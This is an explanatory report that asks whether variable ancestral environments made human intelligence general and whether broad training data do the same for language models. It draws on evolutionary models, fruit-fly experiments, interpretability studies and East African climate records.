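# Variable Environments, Broad Training Data and the Origin of General-Purpose Intelligence

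## The comparison and the terms it uses

This report is about whether unpredictable surroundings made human thought general, and whether broad training data does the same to artificial neural networks, the computer systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. If both are true, a further question is whether the same process explains the two cases or they only look alike. Anthropologists have long argued over which features of the ancestral environment shaped the human mind. More recently, machine-learning researchers have argued over why a network trained only to predict text turns out to be useful for so much else.

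Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, compared the two literatures and urged AI researchers to borrow from hypotheses about human evolution. They also reported a growing agreement in their field that "intelligence is only as general as its environment requires". On that view, human intelligence fits human ecology and its generality is limited, so "general" is a matter of degree for people as well as machines.

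### Natural selection and plasticity

Natural selection requires that individuals differ, that offspring inherit some of the differences, and that these differences affect how many offspring survive. Over many generations, the favourable variants spread. Selection cannot anticipate future conditions, so it is hard to explain how it could favour general intelligence, which includes an ability to handle conditions that no ancestor had met. Richard Potts proposed one answer, the variability selection hypothesis, in which large, inconsistent shifts in selective conditions over many generations favour adaptations for coping with novelty.

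Plasticity is the capacity of one genotype (an organism's inherited instructions) to produce different traits or behaviour in different conditions. Tadpoles that sense a predator change their behaviour within an hour and the shape of their bodies and tails over about a week. Learning is a form of plasticity in which an animal's own past guides what it does next. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier give a rough rule for which kind of behaviour suits which environment. Constant surroundings may favour inborn behaviour. Varying surroundings may favour an inborn ability to switch between behaviours, and learning is especially useful where conditions change noticeably between generations but slowly within one.

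### Pretraining, gradient descent and in-context learning

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of the model's training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) says this text usually includes encyclopedias, academic articles, books, websites and computer code. The pretraining distribution is the mixture of sources, subjects and tasks in the text.

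The learning consists of changes to the network's weights, numbers that set the strength of the connections between its artificial neurons. They start out random. After each batch of predictions the training program computes a loss, a single number that is large when the predictions were bad. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This quantity is the slope, or gradient, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step against it:

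new weight = old weight − (step size × slope)

A toy network with one weight *w* might have a loss of (*w* − 3)². At *w* = 5 the slope of the loss is 4, so a step size of 0.1 lowers the weight to 4.6. Further steps bring it closer to 3, where the loss is zero. Training a language model adjusts billions of weights at once in the same way. Each step uses only a random sample of the training text, so engineers call the method stochastic gradient descent.

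After pretraining, the model's weights stay fixed unless someone trains it further. In-context learning is when the model solves a new task from examples or instructions in its input, with no change to its weights. For example, if the input contains a few English sentences with their French translations, then an English sentence alone, the model can continue with the French. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) points out that such learning is transient.

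Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, where they described in-context learning as an inner loop and pretraining as the outer loop around it. They deliberately left open whether the model learns a new task from the examples in its input or recognises one from its training. In one test, GPT-3 had to recover words that had a random punctuation mark or space inserted between every two letters. It succeeded about 8% of the time with instructions alone and about 67% of the time with a hundred examples in the input. Brown and colleagues took this as a sign that GPT-3 was learning from the examples, since such puzzles are unlikely to occur in web text, though they could not be certain of that. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) leans towards the other explanation and describes in-context learning as a way to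 activate knowledge from pretraining.

The two loops suggest an analogy in which pretraining corresponds to evolution and in-context learning to learning within a lifetime. The analogy is loose, because pretraining also corresponds to much of the learning done in childhood. *Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) observes that evolution gives a child the ability to acquire a language, while a language model starts without that ability and has to extract from trillions of tokens what people partly inherit and partly learn.

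### Three meanings of "general"

Writers on both sides use "general" to mean at least three different things, and much of the disagreement comes from shifting between these meanings.

Generality sometimes means breadth, or good performance on many known tasks. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) use the term this way in *On the Measure of a Model*, where they argue that evaluators should drop the vague notion of intelligence and measure how widely and reliably a model performs.

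General intelligence can also mean competence on new tasks. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) defines general intelligence partly by whether skills carry over when the rules of the environment change, for instance when different actions are available or the same action has a different effect. An agent could do well on many fixed tests and still fail under that kind of change.

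The remaining meaning is a general-purpose mechanism, which is one internal process that a system reuses across many kinds of problem, including new kinds. A list of test scores does not establish that a system has such a mechanism, because the scores do not show how the system gets its answers.

Suppose two machines add whole numbers from 0 to 99. One stores a table of 10,000 entries, with an answer for every pair. The other stores the hundred sums of single digits and a rule for working through the columns from the right, carrying a 1 when a column passes 9. Both give the same answers within that range, so no test of their answers there can tell them apart. The table has no entry for 347 + 285, but the second machine can get 632 using the sums and rule it already has.

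The table machine can be broad as well. If it is also given a table of subtractions, a list of capital cities and a phrase book, it does well at four kinds of known task that share no process. Breadth therefore does not imply a general-purpose mechanism, but it does increase the storage needed without one. An addition table for numbers up to 999 needs a million entries and one for five-digit numbers needs ten billion, whereas the procedure for addition stays the same size. The basic intuition behind the claim about training data is that a network with limited room can store the answers to a few tasks but not to all of them.

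Philosophers call the extreme case Blockhead. In 1981 Ned Block imagined a machine that converses like an adult human only because a large team of researchers has written down a good reply to anything a questioner might say. Most philosophers deny that such a machine would be intelligent, because they think intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour and not on the behaviour alone. Millière and Buckner suggest treating Blockhead as the null hypothesis about language models, the default explanation that evidence has to refute, and they think the evidence does refute it.

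In principle, withholding some arithmetic problems from training is a simple way to test whether a model calculates answers or looks them up. *Arithmetic with Language Models* (2023) describes a small network trained on three quarters of a set of 16,384 binary problems and tested on the rest. A lookup table built from the training problems could not answer the others. The study also includes a control with random answers, which follow no rule and can only be memorized. The test is harder for a model trained on web text, because nobody chose which sums it would see. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17, although the model answered about 80% correctly. Its mistakes included failing to carry a 1, which is an error of calculation rather than lookup.

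Real networks, however, do not divide neatly into tables and procedures. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the neurons that matter for arithmetic in several language models and found what they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than a stored list of sums or anything like column addition. On the problem 226 − 68, one neuron slightly raises the score of every answer between 150 and 180, other neurons respond to other patterns in the numbers, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest score. Heuristics combined in this way can produce correct answers that were never stored. Success on withheld problems therefore rules out a plain table but does not establish a single procedure, and competence on new tasks does not guarantee a general-purpose mechanism.

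Memory can also be part of such a mechanism. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model from the AI company Anthropic, adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates the rough size of the sum. Another finds the last digit, using the memorised fact that a 6 and a 9 make a number ending in 5. The same stored fact is active when the model continues a table of astronomical measurements or a column of costs, and when it predicts the year in an academic citation from the journal's volume number. When the researchers swapped it for the equivalent fact about 9 and 9, the predicted year moved from 1995 to 1998. This entry in a lookup table is general, if only within addition, because the model reuses it across different tasks. When asked how it had reached 95, the model described carrying the 1 instead of the pathways the researchers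 had traced. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the case shows that such reuse exists but not how common it is.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms in place, the argument by analogy runs as follows.

1. Variable environments selected for general-purpose mechanisms in humans.
2. Training data are varied in the relevant sense.
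3. Gradient descent responds to variety as natural selection does.
4. The mechanism that results in a network is of the same kind as the human one.

The conclusion is that broad pretraining produces general-purpose mechanisms for the same reason that human evolution did. If premise 1 is false, human evolution no longer provides evidence about networks, but broad data may still make them general, and experiments on networks could show this directly. A sound account of human origins shows nothing about networks unless premises 2 and 3 also hold.

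Testing premise 1 requires dated climate records from the places where human ancestors lived. In *Environmental Hypotheses of Hominin Evolution* (1998), Potts proposed looking for key adaptations that first appear in periods of greater fluctuation, and for populations that persist in one locality while the habitat around them changes. Evidence that the climate fluctuated is not enough, because a population can follow its preferred habitat as it moves and so live in fairly steady conditions. Even if brain growth coincided with greater fluctuation, a larger brain might house more specialised skills rather than a more general one. Comparing living species could help to resolve this, as could weighing rival explanations such as the cognitive niche, a way of life that depends on causal reasoning, shared knowledge and cooperation to overcome the fixed defences of plants and animals.

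Whether premise 2 holds depends mostly on what "in the relevant sense" means. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits the 2019 paper on GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, with the idea that a model learning to predict varied text is implicitly training on many tasks at once. But in Potts's hypothesis, variety means change over time, so a trait that helped one generation can handicap a later one. A text corpus in random order presents all its variety throughout training. Relevant evidence would come from experiments that raise task diversity, the number and spread of distinct tasks, while holding the number of examples fixed, and from experiments that compare a mixture of tasks with a shifting sequence of them.

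The most explicit statements concern Premise 3. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) treats the random starting weights as the variation and gradient descent as a strong and highly directed selective force. The obvious objection is that gradient descent is directed, whereas mutations are not biased towards what an organism needs. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) replies that breeders also steer variation, and that selective breeding is still selection even though it is not called natural.

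Evolution and gradient descent are also linked mathematically. Suppose someone makes tiny random changes to a network's weights and accepts or rejects each according to its effect on the loss. *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent* (2020) proves that, as the changes shrink, this procedure becomes equivalent to gradient descent with added noise. The proof covers how a single network moves on a given loss function, but not the question at issue, which is what happens when the data become more varied. To test that, researchers would have to expose evolving populations and trained networks to matched narrow and broad conditions and see whether both turn from specialists into generalists, and at similar points. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) describes shallow and general circuits (groups of connected components that do a particular job) as competing for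 limited capacity, with the data in each stretch of training determining which prevail. Researchers could also track this competition inside one network.

Premise 4 needs evidence from inside the network, as Blockhead shows. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) notes that the training data and the internal mechanisms are usually both unknown, which makes it hard to tell a general ability from memory of similar examples or from a shortcut. The most useful studies will therefore use models whose training data are on record, test them on tasks absent from those data, and intervene on the suspected mechanism. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher interviewed in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), warns that a prominent structure may be left over from early training and no longer useful. She recommends checking whether a structure and the ability it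 supposedly explains arise together during training.

The comparison also needs a definition of "the same kind". Neurons and network weights differ too much to match part by part, so the comparison must be of function. One candidate is retargetable search, which compares possible actions or plans against a goal and still works when given a different goal. But no one has a complete description of the human mechanism to compare with a network, and premise 4 can be no more precise than premise 1's account of human thought.

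## How changing environments can select for flexibility

Scientific American's *Humans May Be the Most Adaptive Species* reports that evolutionary geneticists were sceptical when Potts first described variability selection in 1996, because they understood evolution as matching animals to their surroundings. Potts agrees that selection cannot anticipate future conditions. He called variability selection a form of natural selection in *Climate and human evolution*, a 2016 interview, and his papers explain the resulting adaptations by a lineage's past.

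### Potts's mechanism

Suppose a lineage lives through repeated, large changes in vegetation, water and animal life over hundreds of thousands of years. Each change alters which traits help individuals leave the most offspring. If a wet phase turns grassland into woodland, for example, bodies and habits that suit woodland spread, but they become a handicap when the climate dries. Traits that suit open ground then spread until the rain returns. Some individuals carry genes that help them manage in unfamiliar surroundings. They may never be the most successful in any one phase, but they avoid the worst losses when conditions change. Potts argues that over many such reversals, habitat-specific traits decline and genes for versatile mechanisms build up.

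Potts and Faith (2015), in *Alternating high and low climate variability*, point out that "variability" in "variability selection" refers to the environment that causes the selection. Variable behaviour is a possible result but not part of the definition. They call the general result adaptability, which can mean that a population's members endure change, thrive in new conditions, spread to new habitats or respond to their surroundings in new ways.

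Variability selection does not require intelligence. One of Potts's own examples is walking upright. He suggests that the earliest hominins (humans and their two-legged relatives since the split from the chimpanzee lineage) could both climb and walk, so they could use dense woods and open country as each came and went. This way of moving lasted for two million years or more. A body that works in both settings is versatile even if the animal learns nothing. Even if variability selection occurred, it would take a further argument to show why it would produce general-purpose intelligence and not just a broad diet or a versatile way of moving.

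Most older explanations of human evolution are based on a single type of habitat. The savanna hypothesis holds that dry, open country favoured upright walking, stone tools and larger brains. In the ice-age hypothesis, the cold of Europe and northern Asia plays the same role. In both, selection acts in one direction for a long time and adapts a species to one kind of place. Such a place could favour a large brain if its problems were hard enough, but the brain would be adapted to those particular problems.

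The seasonality hypothesis is closer to Potts's. It concerns variation within a lifetime, such as rainy and dry seasons or good and bad years. Potts draws here on the anthropologist Robert Foley, who argued that savanna animals adapt to the pattern of variation because every generation lives through the cycle of plentiful and scarce resources.

The two hypotheses differ more clearly in how often the changes recur than in how large they are. On size, Potts writes that the long-term sum of habitat change far exceeds seasonal variation, but he also quotes two climatologists who call the seasonal cycle the largest climate change known, because North American temperatures differ far more between winter and summer than average temperatures do between glacial and interglacial periods. Winter, however, returns in every generation, so selection can favor a specific response to it, such as a thicker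 coat or a habit of storing food. A change that last happened 500 generations ago exerts no such steady pressure.

### Why steady results can beat a higher average

A type that is never the best can still win. Suppose, for example, that wet and dry generations are equally common, and let fitness be the factor by which a lineage multiplies in one generation. A wet-country specialist has a fitness of 1.5 in wet generations and 0.5 in dry ones, while a generalist has a fitness of 0.95 in both.

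The specialist has the higher ordinary average, 1.0 against 0.95. But growth multiplies from one generation to the next. A wet generation followed by a dry one turns 1,000 specialists into 1,500 and then into 750, while 1,000 generalists become 950 and then about 902. The average that predicts long-run growth is therefore the geometric mean, which comes from multiplying the factors and taking the root:

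specialist: √(1.5 × 0.5) ≈ 0.87

generalist: √(0.95 × 0.95) = 0.95

After twenty generations, half of them wet, the 1,000 specialists would have about 56 descendants and the 1,000 generalists about 358. Whether a lineage shrinks depends on the overall level of reproduction. If both types left a tenth more offspring in every generation, the generalists would grow by 4.5% a generation and the specialists would still decline.

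This result depends on a whole generation facing the same conditions. Richard Levins, in *Evolution in Changing Environments* (1968), called an environment coarse-grained if each individual spends its life in one set of conditions and fine-grained if it meets many. Suppose every individual lived through equal stretches of wet and dry weather, and its offspring from each stretch were added together. The specialist would then have a fitness of 1.0 in every generation and would beat the generalist. With the same fitness values, which type wins depends on whether conditions vary within lifetimes or between them, at least where a single bad season does not kill. To that extent, Potts has good reason to treat long-term change as a selective force separate from seasonality.

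### The timescale objection

The order of wet and dry generations does not affect the geometric mean, but it can determine whether a type survives. East Africa's rainfall followed cycles of about 20,000 years, and Potts and Faith infer from Mediterranean sediments that the wet part of each cycle lasted between 8,000 and 12,000 years. That is 400 to 600 consecutive generations at 20 years each, the generation length that Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015) use for human ancestry in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*.

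The generalist in the example could not last nearly so long. Ten wet generations would cut its numbers to about 1% of the specialist's, if they started level. A much milder handicap is still a serious problem. Suppose that a flexible type reproduces only 1% less than the specialist in each wet generation. Its numbers relative to the specialist's then fall over 400 generations to

0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018

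or about 2% of the starting ratio. After 600 generations the figure is about a quarter of 1%. In a population of 10,000 that began half flexible, about 180 flexible individuals would remain after 400 generations and 24 after 600. If only one individual in a hundred was flexible at the start, about two would remain after 400 generations, and ordinary bad luck could remove them.

Any flexible organisms that survived would do very well. Suppose that a specialist in the wrong phase reproduces 3% less than one in the right phase, while the flexible type always reproduces 1% less than a specialist in the right phase. Over a full cycle of 400 wet and 400 dry generations, the flexible type's numbers would grow about 63-fold relative to either specialist's. The objection is therefore that the flexible type might die out before it could benefit from this long-run advantage.

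Slow change creates a further difficulty for the flexible type. A few specialists for dry country may survive the wet phase in some corner of the range, or mutation may produce them again. When the climate dries, they can spread, so the flexible type has to compete with newly matched specialists as well as the old, mismatched ones. Biologists use the term "genetic tracking" for this replacement of one inherited trait by another. If each phase lasts long enough for the replacement to finish, specialists have the advantage most of the time.

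Potts and Faith acknowledge that the fitness cost is a controversial aspect of the model. They reply that a flexible type may have lower fitness than a specialist in an existing habitat but gains higher fitness over many generations of heightened variability. They add that the variability has to last, because an early return to stable conditions could interrupt the process. The eras of high variability that they consider most important each lasted more than 192,000 years, long enough for nine or ten wet phases. The length of these eras increases the eventual fitness gain, but it does not explain how the flexible type survives even the first phase.

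The same paper supports a better defence. Potts and Faith stress that the long cycles changed the length and intensity of the rainy seasons, so even wet phases were not uniform. If flexibility helped individuals cope with irregular seasons, its net disadvantage within a phase could be well below 1%. At 0.1% per generation, the flexible type would keep 67% of its relative numbers after 400 generations. The mechanism would then be viable, but it would depend partly on variation within lifetimes, which is part of the rival hypothesis.

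Faster swings would also help the flexible type persist. Potts describes oscillations in Greenland's ice cores that lasted around 1,000 years, or 50 generations. Over that time, a flexible type with a 1% disadvantage per generation would keep about 60% of its relative numbers. But Antarctic ice cores show no such abrupt changes, so it isn't safe to assume that tropical Africa had them.

Potts and Faith also cite experiments, chiefly one on bacteria reported in *Second-Order Selection for Evolvability in a Large Escherichia coli Population* (Woods et al., 2011). They read it as showing that organisms with lower competitive fitness can succeed in a variable environment if they have more potential to adapt further. Woods and colleagues revived frozen bacteria from an early point in a long-running evolution experiment and compared types that later took over with types that later died out. The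 eventual winners were less fit at that early point. When the researchers reran evolution from the same ancestors, the eventual winners tended to overtake the others again, because better mutations were still available to them.

This is good evidence that a type can fall behind at first and still win, but weak evidence for variability selection, because the bacteria lived on the same sugar medium every day and the winners kept adapting to those constant conditions. The winners were also no more flexible as individuals; their advantage was that their descendants could adapt further. Each flask also held millions of cells, so a type that fell to 2% of the population was unlikely to die out by chance, a risk that would have been much greater in a small population of apes.

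### Which kind of change favours which response

So far, "flexible" has meant only that a type does tolerably well in both conditions. A type can achieve this in several ways, most of which involve no learning. To compare them, we can add a dry-country specialist to the example, with a fitness of 0.5 in wet generations and 1.5 in dry ones.

A genotype could instead produce wet and dry specialists at random, half of each. In any generation half the offspring thrive and half do badly, so the lineage multiplies by (1.5 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.0 whatever the weather. This is bet-hedging, a strategy that gives up some success in the best conditions to avoid disaster in the worst. The generalist also hedges, by making every individual the same safe compromise, but the random mixture does better in this example. Burnham and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment by Beaumont and others (2009) in which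 selection favoured new forms, and some populations of bacteria evolved to produce different forms at random.

A plastic genotype develops whichever form suits the conditions, provided that some cue reveals them in time. If individuals read the cue correctly a fraction *a* of the time, and the machinery for doing so costs *c*, the lineage multiplies by

1.5*a* + 0.5(1 − *a*) − *c* = 0.5 + *a* − *c*

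The result is 1.2 when the cue is right 80% of the time and the penalty is 0.1. The table compares this with the results for the other strategies.

| Genotype | Wet generation | Dry generation | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet-country specialist | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Generalist | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Random mixture of specialists | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Plastic type, right 80% of the time | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

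Plasticity is an advantage only because of the cue. If the cue is right only half the time, the plastic type's fitness falls to 0.9, below the generalist's. The cue must be even more reliable if a wrong cue misleads everyone in the same generation, because the errors then no longer average out. In that case, it has to be right in about 63% of generations for the plastic type to equal the random mixture, even without any fitness penalty for plasticity.

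Which of these strategies evolves depends mainly on how fast conditions change relative to the length of a generation and how well present evidence predicts future conditions. *Evolutionary Tipping Points in the Capacity to Adapt to Environmental Change* (Botero et al., 2015) describes a computer simulation that varied both. Genetic tracking evolved when change was slow, plasticity when change was faster and predictable, and bet-hedging when it was faster and unpredictable. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, and a population could die out when conditions crossed one because the strategy it had evolved no longer worked.

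Learning differs from most plasticity in where the response comes from. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, gives the example of birds that begin courtship as the days lengthen. Natural selection produced that response over many generations, and it is specific to day length and breeding. A bird that learns to press a lever for food acquires the response within its own life, from the results of its actions, although none of its ancestors encountered a lever. This makes learning the kind of plasticity most relevant to general intelligence. It also means that an animal must be able to use earlier events in its life as a guide to later ones.

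In *Change, Regularity, and Value in the Evolution of Animal Learning* (1991), David Stephens separated regularity within a lifetime from regularity between generations. If conditions stay the same from parents to offspring, an inborn response works well enough and learning adds little. If they change so erratically that past experience doesn't help predict current conditions, there is nothing useful to learn. Learning is most advantageous where conditions differ between generations but hold steady within a lifetime. Nisioti and Moulin-Frier later took up a rough rule based on this result.

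Dunlap, Austin and Figueiredo (2019), in *Components of change and the evolution of learning in theory and experiment*, report a consensus that the predictability and timescale of change are crucial to whether learning evolves. They also warn that the definition of change differs markedly between models. Two theorists with consistent models can therefore disagree about whether "a changing environment" favours learning.

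### Fruit-fly experiments on the evolution of learning

Researchers cannot repeat human evolution under a different climate, but they can study evolution experimentally in fruit flies, which produce a new generation in as little as two weeks. In *Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies*, Mery and Kawecki (2002) kept populations for 51 generations under conditions they expected to favour learning.

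In each generation, the flies could lay eggs on either of two surfaces, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple. For the first three hours, one surface also contained quinine, which is bitter and which flies can taste but not smell. The researchers then supplied fresh surfaces without quinine. A fly that remembered which fruit had been bitter would still avoid it and lay its eggs on the other. They bred the next generation only from eggs laid on the fruit that had not been bitter. The bitter fruit alternated between generations, so an inborn preference for orange would help in one generation and harm in the next, but a fly's own experience remained reliable until it had laid its eggs.

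The original flies showed no detectable learning in this test. Within two dozen generations, all the selected populations showed clear learning, while unselected control populations still showed none. The controls could reach similar scores, but they needed longer training and had lost most of what they had learned after an hour. The selected flies still showed a detectable effect after three hours.

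Kawecki's group then tested whether the flies had only become better at judging fruit. They put about 50 flies at a time in a tube, passed one odour through it while shaking the flies violently for one second in every five, and then passed a second odour through without shaking. Later the flies could choose between the two odours at a fork. The selected populations avoided the odour paired with shaking substantially better than the controls, and after repeated training they remembered it better a day later. The stimuli, the punishment and the behaviour all differed from those in the selection regime, so selection on a single narrow task had produced a fairly general improvement in learning to avoid unpleasant things.

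The flies faced one problem whose answer kept changing, but the genetic changes that helped them with it seem to have acted on machinery that other kinds of learning also use. This matters for the wider argument because the mechanism's breadth did not come from exposure to a wide range of problems. Kawecki makes a similar point about people, whose ability to solve differential equations cannot have helped their hunter-gatherer ancestors and so must be a by-product of selection for something else.

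Larvae from the populations selected for better learning competed less well for food, and the adults had shorter lives. Conversely, when researchers selected flies for delayed ageing or for larvae that tolerated poor food, the flies' learning declined. Kawecki suggests that these trade-offs may explain why wild flies have not already evolved the better learning that their genes allow. The human brain also needs a lot of energy for its size, using about 20% of the body's energy at rest while making up about 2% of an adult's weight. In infants, the share of energy can reach 50%.

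Mery and Kawecki showed that learning can evolve when the best choice keeps changing and experience is dependable. Both conditions were present throughout, so they did not show which mattered. Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, separated the fixity of the best action (how consistently the same choice is best across generations) from the reliability of experience (how well a fly's past experience predicts which choice will be best). The experiment ran for 30 generations, according to Aimee Dunlap's doctoral thesis, *Change and reliability in the evolution of learning and memory* (Dunlap-Lehtilä, 2009), which reports that the combination of the two variables determined whether learning or non-learning evolved. Burnham and colleagues, two of whom ran the study, describe some of its environments as selecting against learning.

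In its simplest form, the rule compares *F*, the probability that an inborn preference is right, with *R*, the probability that a learned one is right. If a right choice is equally beneficial in either case, selection favors learning only when *R* exceeds *F* by enough to outweigh the disadvantages of learning.

Suppose that orange is the better surface in 90% of generations and that experience is right 80% of the time. Flies with an inborn preference for orange then do better than learners, even though the better surface sometimes changes. If each surface is equally likely to be better in any generation, the inborn preference is right only half the time and learners do better. But if experience is also right only half the time, learners gain nothing and still have the drawbacks of learning. The better surface is equally variable in the last two cases, but learning is favoured only in the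 one where experience is a reliable guide.

Reliability can also shape what animals learn about. In *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) varied how well smells and colours predicted the right choice for flies. The thesis describes a 40-generation experiment of the same design, in which the flies could face any combination of reliable and unreliable smells and colours. Where smells were reliable, the flies evolved to learn better about smells than about colours, and the reverse happened where colours were reliable. Together with the success of Kawecki's flies with the shaken tube, this suggests that selection can improve learning broadly but can also tune it to one sense, so an environment that rewards learning does not necessarily produce a general ability.

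The same rule is a problem for a simple reading of Potts's hypothesis. In a wet phase of 400 generations, all but one generation has the same climate as its parents. Once selection has adjusted inborn behaviour to the wet conditions, that behaviour will nearly always suit the next generation's climate, so *F* is close to 1 and learning adds almost nothing. These long phases are also the ones that threaten the flexible type with extinction.

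Variability alone therefore does not favour learning. A fluctuating climate could have favoured it only if it affected individuals on a much shorter timescale, for instance by changing where food grew or which animals competed for it every few generations. Those local conditions also had to last long enough for individuals to benefit from learning them. A climate record can show large swings over thousands of years without showing whether either condition was met.

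## What the climate, fossil and comparative records show

Variability selection could work in principle but may not have happened. Potts and Faith made the most direct test of whether the main steps in human evolution cluster in the periods when the climate fluctuated most.

### Orbital cycles and first appearances

They built a calendar of past climate from the Earth's orbit, which can be calculated millions of years back. The slow wobble of the Earth's axis, called precession, changes which season falls when the planet is closest to the sun. This strengthens and weakens the tropical rains over the 20,000-year cycle described earlier. The effect grows with eccentricity, which is how far the orbit departs from a circle. If the orbit were circular, the distance to the sun would never change and this cycle in the rains would disappear. Eccentricity rises and falls in cycles of about 100,000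 and 413,000 years, so strong wet–dry cycles come in groups with calmer intervals between them.

Potts and Faith classed the climate as calm when eccentricity was at least one standard deviation (a measure of typical spread) below its average for the past five million years, and as highly variable the rest of the time. This gave 32 high-variability stages lasting between 19,000 and 328,000 years. Potts and Faith focused on the eight longest, because a new adaptation needs time to arise, spread and leave a trace in the ground.

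The cut-off is so low that, if eccentricity followed a bell curve, about 84% of the five million years would count as highly variable, and almost any event would fall in one of the 32 stages. The eight longest stages cover 42.7% of that time, so much of the rest must belong to shorter high-variability stages. The comparison is therefore between long variable periods and a mixture of shorter variable periods and stable ones, rather than between variable and stable climates.

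The orbital calendar agrees fairly well with sediment records. Wind carries dust from north-east Africa and Arabia to the floor of the Arabian Sea, and dark layers of mud called sapropels form in the eastern Mediterranean when the Nile floods heavily. If the calendar is right, both records should become more erratic at the start of each high-variability stage and steadier at its end. The dust record changed in the predicted direction at 53 of 60 transitions and the sapropel record at 37 of 59. Chance would give about 30 in each case, so the dust supports the calendar strongly and the sapropels support it more weakly. Olorgesailie, a basin in southern Kenya rich in stone tools, provides local evidence. Its older rocks span about 700,000 years, but 21 of the 30 large changes in its landscape fall within a single 200,000-year stage.

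To test the link with evolution, Potts and Faith placed the evolutionary events at random dates across the five million years and counted how many fell in the eight long stages. They repeated this 5,000 times. The p-value is the share of random runs in which at least as many events fell in those stages as with the real dates.

| Events | Real matches | Random runs that did as well | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
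| First appearances of hominin species | 8 of 9 | 119 | 0.024 |
| Last appearances | 4 of 7 | 3,460 | 0.692 |
| New technologies and dispersals | 6 of 7 | 207 | 0.041 |

The last appearances match no better than chance. The other two results pass the usual threshold of 0.05, but neither would pass the stricter threshold of about 0.017 that statisticians often use for three tests. Both results also depend on very few events. By a rough calculation that gives every event the same chance of a match, losing one match would raise the p-value to about 0.1 for first appearances and about 0.17 for technology and dispersal. One match is already uncertain, because the earliest East African *Homo erectus*, a large-bodied species that later spread across Asia, dates to between 1.90 and 1.88 million years ago and may predate the stage it matches, which begins 1.888 million years ago. The random runs also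 treat the species as independent, although *Homo habilis* and *Homo rudolfensis* first appear at almost the same time and a single rich deposit could account for both.

Potts and Faith checked whether variable periods preserved more fossils and found the reverse where the records are best. At Hadar in Ethiopia, hominin fossils are about four times as common per 100,000 years outside the long variable stage as inside it. Better preservation therefore doesn't explain the matches, though small sample sizes still might.

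### Lake cores and climate pulses

Maslin, Shultz and Trauth (2015), in *A synthesis of the theories and concepts of early human evolution*, describe a more detailed pattern, which they call pulsed climate variability. East Africa became drier over several million years, but every 400,000 or 800,000 years there was an episode in which deep lakes filled the Rift Valley and dried up, usually four or five times. Some lakes seem to have appeared within a few hundred years, lasted for thousands, and then grown and shrunk erratically for up to 2,000 years before vanishing. A few hundred years is perhaps 10 to 20 generations, which is much shorter than the 400-generation phases that are difficult for a flexible type, but still longer than a lifetime.

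Maslin and colleagues apply this framework only up to about 800,000 years ago, when the growing ice ages began to complicate the tropical climate. Brain size rose especially fast after that date, so the framework does not cover one of the main things to be explained.

*Increased ecological resource variability during a critical transition in hominin evolution* (Potts et al., 2020) uses a core drilled about 24 kilometres from the Olorgesailie archaeological sites. The supply of resources was fairly stable until about 400,000 years ago, when fresh water, grassland and tree cover began to fluctuate more and more. Both climate and movements of the Earth's crust contributed to this change. Between 500,000 and 300,000 years ago, toolmakers in the area replaced large Acheulean hand-axes with smaller, more varied Middle Stone Age tools. Many of the large grazing mammals also changed during this period.

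The other long core comes from Chew Bahir, a lake basin in southern Ethiopia. *Pleistocene climate variability in eastern Africa influenced hominin evolution* (Foerster, Asrat and colleagues, 2022) divides the past 620,000 years into 13 episodes, using the ratio of potassium to zirconium in the mud as a measure of dryness. Conditions were mostly wet and fairly stable, with some abrupt interruptions, until about 275,000 years ago, when the swings became larger and more frequent. The oldest known Middle Stone Age tools in Ethiopia, from Gademotta, are about 279,000 years old, and the earliest *Homo sapiens* fossils in eastern Africa also belong to the more variable period.

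The cores fit the idea that instability encouraged new behaviour less well together than they do separately. At Olorgesailie, the Middle Stone Age had fully replaced the Acheulean by about 320,000 years ago, some 45,000 years before the lasting rise in variability at Chew Bahir. The hypothesis could still hold if each population responded to its own surroundings, which is reasonable, but then one core can't represent the climate of the region. Conditions at Chew Bahir were also mostly stable and wet during much of the period when human brains were growing fastest.

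Foerster and colleagues offer a more specific mechanism for the rapid swings. They argue that people could cope with a 20,000-year cycle by moving, but that Chew Bahir also had swings lasting under 1,000 years, which were too quick for this where good habitat was patchy. These swings were also too quick for genetic adaptation in a species that breeds slowly, so people probably relied on social learning. This would explain how people used an existing ability to learn, but not how that ability evolved.

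Hominins may also have avoided the variability. Timmermann, Yun and colleagues (2022), in *Climate effects on archaic human habitats and species successions*, combined a simulation of the past two million years of climate with 3,245 dated records of fossils and tools. They found that Early Pleistocene hominins settled mainly where the long orbital cycles had weak effects. After the ice ages lengthened, *Homo heidelbergensis*, a possible ancestor of both Neanderthals and modern humans, spread through a much wider range of environments. Much of the variety this species met came from moving between places rather than from changes in one place.

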